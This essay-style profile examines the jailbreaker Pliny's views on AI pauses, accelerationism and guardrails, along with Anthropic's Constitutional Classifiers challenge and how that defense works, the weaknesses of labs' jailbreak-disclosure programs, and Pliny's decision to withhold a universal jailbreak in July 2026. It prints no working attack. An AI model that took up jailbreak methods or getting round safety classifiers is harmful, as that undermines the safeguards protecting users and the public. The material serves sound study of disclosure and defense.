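Pliny has made no known statement for or against a pause in AI development, and no known comment on the campaign group PauseAI or the slowdown proposals of 2026. In the TWiT interview, Pliny doesn't mention a pause or use the word "decel". This is weak evidence that Pliny has never commented on the subject, because they post often and an offhand remark could easily never have been copied elsewhere.

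*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an essay from the summer of 2026, says that a pause or slowdown had come to seem "pretty likely" after a string of incidents, chiefly a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Its writer had favored a pause but became warier of one after talking to a contributor at a group called Anima Labs. The Fable ban had also added to the debate. Mowshowitz thought the ban was haphazard and destructive, and called it "far out of bounds of what safety advocates have dared propose". The ban had shown that the government was willing to act, and Mowshowitz urged people to work out in advance how to pause development or take down a model properly.

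Several of Pliny's remarks seem relevant to a pause, especially the call on TWiT to explore "as quickly as possible". Pliny was talking about research into the dangers of models, and wanting that research to move fast is compatible with either view on a pause. A halt to training stronger models would leave the existing ones available to study and give researchers more time to catch up. But many people at the labs want both fast exploration and fast development.

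When asked on the same podcast whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was going to happen, Pliny answered "Absolutely" and added that by many perspectives it already had. Someone who believes this might think a pause is too late or overdue. The BASI community's aim of bringing about a benevolent superintelligence is more informative about Pliny's likely view of a pause or ban. If Pliny still holds that aim, it is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it is compatible with a pause of six months or one that lasts until researchers know how to make such a system benevolent.

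### How close Pliny is to the accelerationists

Pliny and the accelerationists both dislike restrictions on what AI may do and distrust the institutions that work on AI safety. A post attributed to Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous co-founder of e/acc, calls the safety field a failure. It is dated 13 June 2026, the day after the Fable directive.

But Pliny takes misalignment seriously and wants a better, bigger and more open safety field. An accelerationist who thinks the danger is mostly imaginary would have no reason to want that.

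They also differ over business. When TWiT's hosts asked why companies make chatbots so humanlike, Pliny said it was an easy move and that the companies were "probably just profit maxing". Pliny wanted the labs to put "AGI for all of us" ahead of their investors' preferences. Many of the loudest opponents of AI regulation, by contrast, are investors. Masnick describes venture capitalists who backed Donald Trump partly because of the Biden administration's mild executive order on AI. When Trump's government shut down Fable, some of them defended the shutdown and others went quiet, which shows that support for AI freedom can depend on who is restricting it. Masnick doesn't call these investors accelerationists, and some accelerationists may have been furious about the ban.

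Pliny differs most from accelerationists in how to think about the models themselves. Accelerationists mostly argue about what AI will do for growth, science or national power, although some also welcome minds that aren't human. Pliny talks about chains, bonds and freedom. On TWiT, Pliny described jailbreaking as "forming bonds with this alien intelligence on the other side" and hoped that people would collaborate with AI in the long term. Similarly, in 2024 Pliny worried that restraining a sentient AI might turn it against humans. This way of thinking gives Pliny a reason to remove restrictions that has nothing to do with how fast AI develops. It could also become a reason to slow down if a company were building minds faster than anyone could learn how to treat them, though Pliny has not drawn that conclusion.

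Pliny's view of the near future is also less optimistic than accelerationist slogans. Pliny told TWiT that people were "a long way off" from a healthy integration with AI, and that getting there would take "a little bit of a fight". Like accelerationists, though, Pliny expects it to turn out well in the end.

None of this makes Pliny a member of e/acc, and they are not known to have claimed to be one. Praise from accelerationists on X wouldn't establish it either, because accelerationists and people who want AI stopped both have reason to welcome the failure of a lab's guardrails.

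## What Pliny's dealings with labs and competitions show

Pliny was on good terms with AI companies well before calling one company's safety layer "authoritarian". By May 2024, Pliny was already doing some paid red teaming. When VentureBeat asked whether any model providers had been in touch, Pliny said they had and were "quite impressed". So getting to know people in the industry didn't keep Pliny from criticizing it.

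Contact with the industry doesn't seem to have changed Pliny's tone much, though some of their later remarks were harsher. In a 2024 interview, they called guardrails "relatively fruitless". In a December 2025 interview, when the labs were giving them some part-time work, they used the word "fruitless" again and said that guardrails lobotomize models, but they also spoke warmly of people at the labs. In June 2026 they complained of "thought police", but this was in a post on X, where people are generally ruder, so the two interviews are a fairer comparison.

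### Paid work and account bans

When TWiT's host asked about a responsible disclosure policy, Pliny said they had done "plenty of responsible disclosures", along with red-teaming contracts and help with some problems they couldn't discuss in much detail. Pliny didn't explain how they decide whether to report a jailbreak to the company first or post it straight to X, or how long a company gets to respond, so this was not really a policy. If the answer is accurate, Pliny had kept some findings private by December 2025, at least for a while, and had accepted some confidentiality. That is a little surprising from the leader of BT6, which turns down work if it can't publish the data. Perhaps those contracts came before BT6's rule, or Pliny thinks a client's problem deserves more privacy than a collection of jailbreak attempts.

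The companies have also treated Pliny as a rule-breaker. OpenAI reportedly banned Pliny's account some time after the 2024 warnings, then reinstated it. The garbled line in the TWiT transcript about bans coming "pretty quickly a few times" fits this, though Pliny didn't name a company there.

A company can hire someone to attack its models and still ban people who do so uninvited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that trying to get harmful output from a model breaks the developers' usage policies, whatever the person's motive. The legal promises that protect other security researchers may not cover jailbreaking. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the labs before release.

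Pliny didn't sound resentful about the bans. They told TWiT that most companies now recognize that the jailbreaks are "free data for them". OpenAI's reinstatement of the account is consistent with that, but could also have another explanation, such as an employee correcting an automated decision. Pliny's dispute with Anthropic centered on who gets to keep such data.

### The Anthropic challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to break a new defense called Constitutional Classifiers. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, quotes the company's paper on how they work. Anthropic writes a "constitution", rules describing which kinds of content are allowed and which are not. It uses the rules to generate artificial examples of both kinds, and trains the classifiers on these. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. One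 classifier checks the model's answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. The research focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had already spent two months testing a prototype that guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. The public round had eight questions and was due to stay open until 10 February.

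Willison was disappointed by the standard Anthropic set in the first test, under which a model could answer nine of the ten questions and still count as unbroken. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Requiring all ten answers makes some sense for a long project such as building a weapon, but nine might be enough for someone who already knew the tenth. Pliny's usual check, a single drug recipe, is much easier for the attacker.

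The main account of Pliny's side is in the Latent Space show notes, where the hosts list interface bugs, judge failures and "goalpost moving". The judge in a contest like this is whatever decides if an answer is detailed enough to count. An unreliable judge can reject a real success or accept a false one, so this complaint would be serious if it were right. But the notes don't describe particular faults or give Anthropic's side, so it is hard to tell whether the faults kept Pliny from winning, or whether Anthropic changed the rules unfairly or was just correcting mistakes during the contest.

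The hosts said the bounty that Pliny sat out was $30,000, twice the maximum in the earlier test. Pliny would still have had to beat the classifiers to win it, so they gave up a chance at the money. That chance may have been good, given Pliny's record, but Anthropic defended this subject unusually hard, and the earlier participants had all failed.

Pliny also demanded that Anthropic make the data public, and this demand doesn't depend on whether the interface worked. In a public challenge, one company can collect thousands of attempts and use them to improve its own product. Participants can't learn from each other's attempts, and rival companies whose models have the same weakness can't learn from them either.

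Publishing a successful entry in this contest would mean releasing a working jailbreak and detailed answers about weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise for the labs' bounty programs. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They also want companies to share jailbreak data with each other regularly. Sharing it would address Pliny's complaint about wasted knowledge but not the demand for openness, because the public would never see the full data. Pliny has accepted that publication can be delayed, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether some of the material should stay secret permanently.

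A competition that Pliny joined willingly would help show which terms they find acceptable. The 2025 HackAPrompt competition may be one, but it is unclear what part, if any, Pliny played in it.

### The jailbreak Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced on X that they had a universal jailbreak and would not publish it. They cited the "political and regulatory climate" and said they feared "more model bans", but denied that publishing the jailbreak would make the world more dangerous. They invited safety and policy experts to get in touch.

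Six weeks earlier, Pliny had announced the "liberation" of Fable 5 in the usual way. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny posted several screenshots to support the claim, along with what Pliny said was the model's internal system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told the outlet that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable's safety measures. So the company and Pliny disagreed about whether there had been a jailbreak even with some of the evidence in public, and in July outsiders had even less evidence to judge by.

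The July claim is plausible, though. Ten days after Pliny's post, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers had found universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models. In research by one of them, combining simple, publicly available techniques produced tens to hundreds of these jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested.

Between Pliny's two announcements, the US government forced a model off the market, reportedly because of a jailbreak. This changed the likely result of publishing a jailbreak. Pliny jailbreaks models so that people can use them without restrictions, but if officials respond by withdrawing the model, nobody can use it at all. Pliny might have lost out personally too, having told VentureBeat in 2024 that they used ChatGPT, Claude or both in "just about every facet" of their online life.

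The pseudonymous accelerationist bayeslord praised the decision, while another user accused Pliny of cowardice. The praise makes sense if bayeslord was mainly worried about regulation, since Pliny had given up a public victory to avoid provoking it. The charge of cowardice is somewhat plausible because Pliny had spent years arguing that jailbreaks should be public. But it isn't clear that Pliny was giving in to anyone. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that they "intensely dislike" being told they can't do something, and nobody is known to have told them not to publish this time.

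Withholding a jailbreak is not in itself responsible disclosure. Pliny invited experts to make contact, but it isn't known whether Pliny told the company or companies whose models were vulnerable. An open invitation on X may seem an odd way to handle a serious weakness, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave show that the official routes were poor:

- **OpenAI and Anthropic** ran bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbade them to discuss even jailbreaks it had already fixed, unless it consented.
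- **Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI** excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, he got only an automated reply.
- **Anthropic's newer program for Fable 5**, which it set up after the ban, was more open. Anyone could report a jailbreak related to cyberattacks without signing an agreement, publish it once they had settled the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. It didn't pay.

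A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is especially awkward to report, because the bounty agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn the other companies. Someone with Pliny's views would also object to promising permanent silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers who have to choose between keeping their findings secret and publishing them on X choose to publish, but in July Pliny did neither.

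Those two writers would disagree with Pliny about the danger. They think posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe because criminals could use it before the company fixes the model. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals had used jailbreaks. Pliny could reply that such groups would otherwise turn to open-weight models. Still, if the reports are right, some dangerous people find jailbreaks worth learning, and a published one would save them work.

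It isn't known who, if anyone, took up Pliny's invitation, or whether Pliny had published the jailbreak by December 2026. No later explanation from Pliny is known either.

### A change of view, of tactics or of manner

Pliny expressly denied that publication would be dangerous, which counts against the possibility that they made the July decision because they had come to think some jailbreaks are too harmful to publish. The decision itself is consistent with such a change of mind, and so is the appeal to safety and policy experts, since only a week earlier Pliny had been telling "AI policy folks" to update their beliefs. Pliny may have been privately worried and unwilling to admit it to an audience that expects defiance, but nothing else in the record suggests this. If they had changed their mind about harm, this was the natural moment to say so, and it would have been a more sympathetic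 reason for holding back than the one they gave.

A tactical change is the simplest explanation, because it is the one Pliny gave. It also fits the timing, so soon after the Fable ban, and it explains how Pliny could withhold the jailbreak while maintaining that it was harmless, since the harm would come from the government's reaction. If so, Pliny's restraint might not last, because Pliny could publish the jailbreak as soon as politicians lost interest, even if the weakness had not been fixed. Concern that the jailbreak could hurt people would be a reason to wait for the fix, so Pliny's later conduct would be the best test of which motive was at work.

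Pliny's decision to hold back a jailbreak in July 2026 was a change in what they do, even if their opinion of guardrails stayed the same. In 2024 they had defended publication as a public service, but two years later they held this jailbreak back because they thought disclosing it might get models banned. They may have held back others before then. They had been doing contract work since at least 2024 and, by their own account, had made many responsible disclosures before July 2026, which people usually make quietly. If so, the July decision was unusual because Pliny announced it, but that doesn't account for the reason they gave.

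So the tactical reading fits best, and the government seems to have influenced the change more than the labs did. Pliny still posted screenshots of Fable 5 in June, despite years of contracts, compliments and account bans.

The July post is also the clearest evidence of Pliny's views on government action against AI models. Pliny described model bans as something to fear and gave up a public success to make one less likely. This is good evidence that they oppose bans like the one on Fable 5, but much weaker evidence about their view of a pause, which needn't take any released model away from users.
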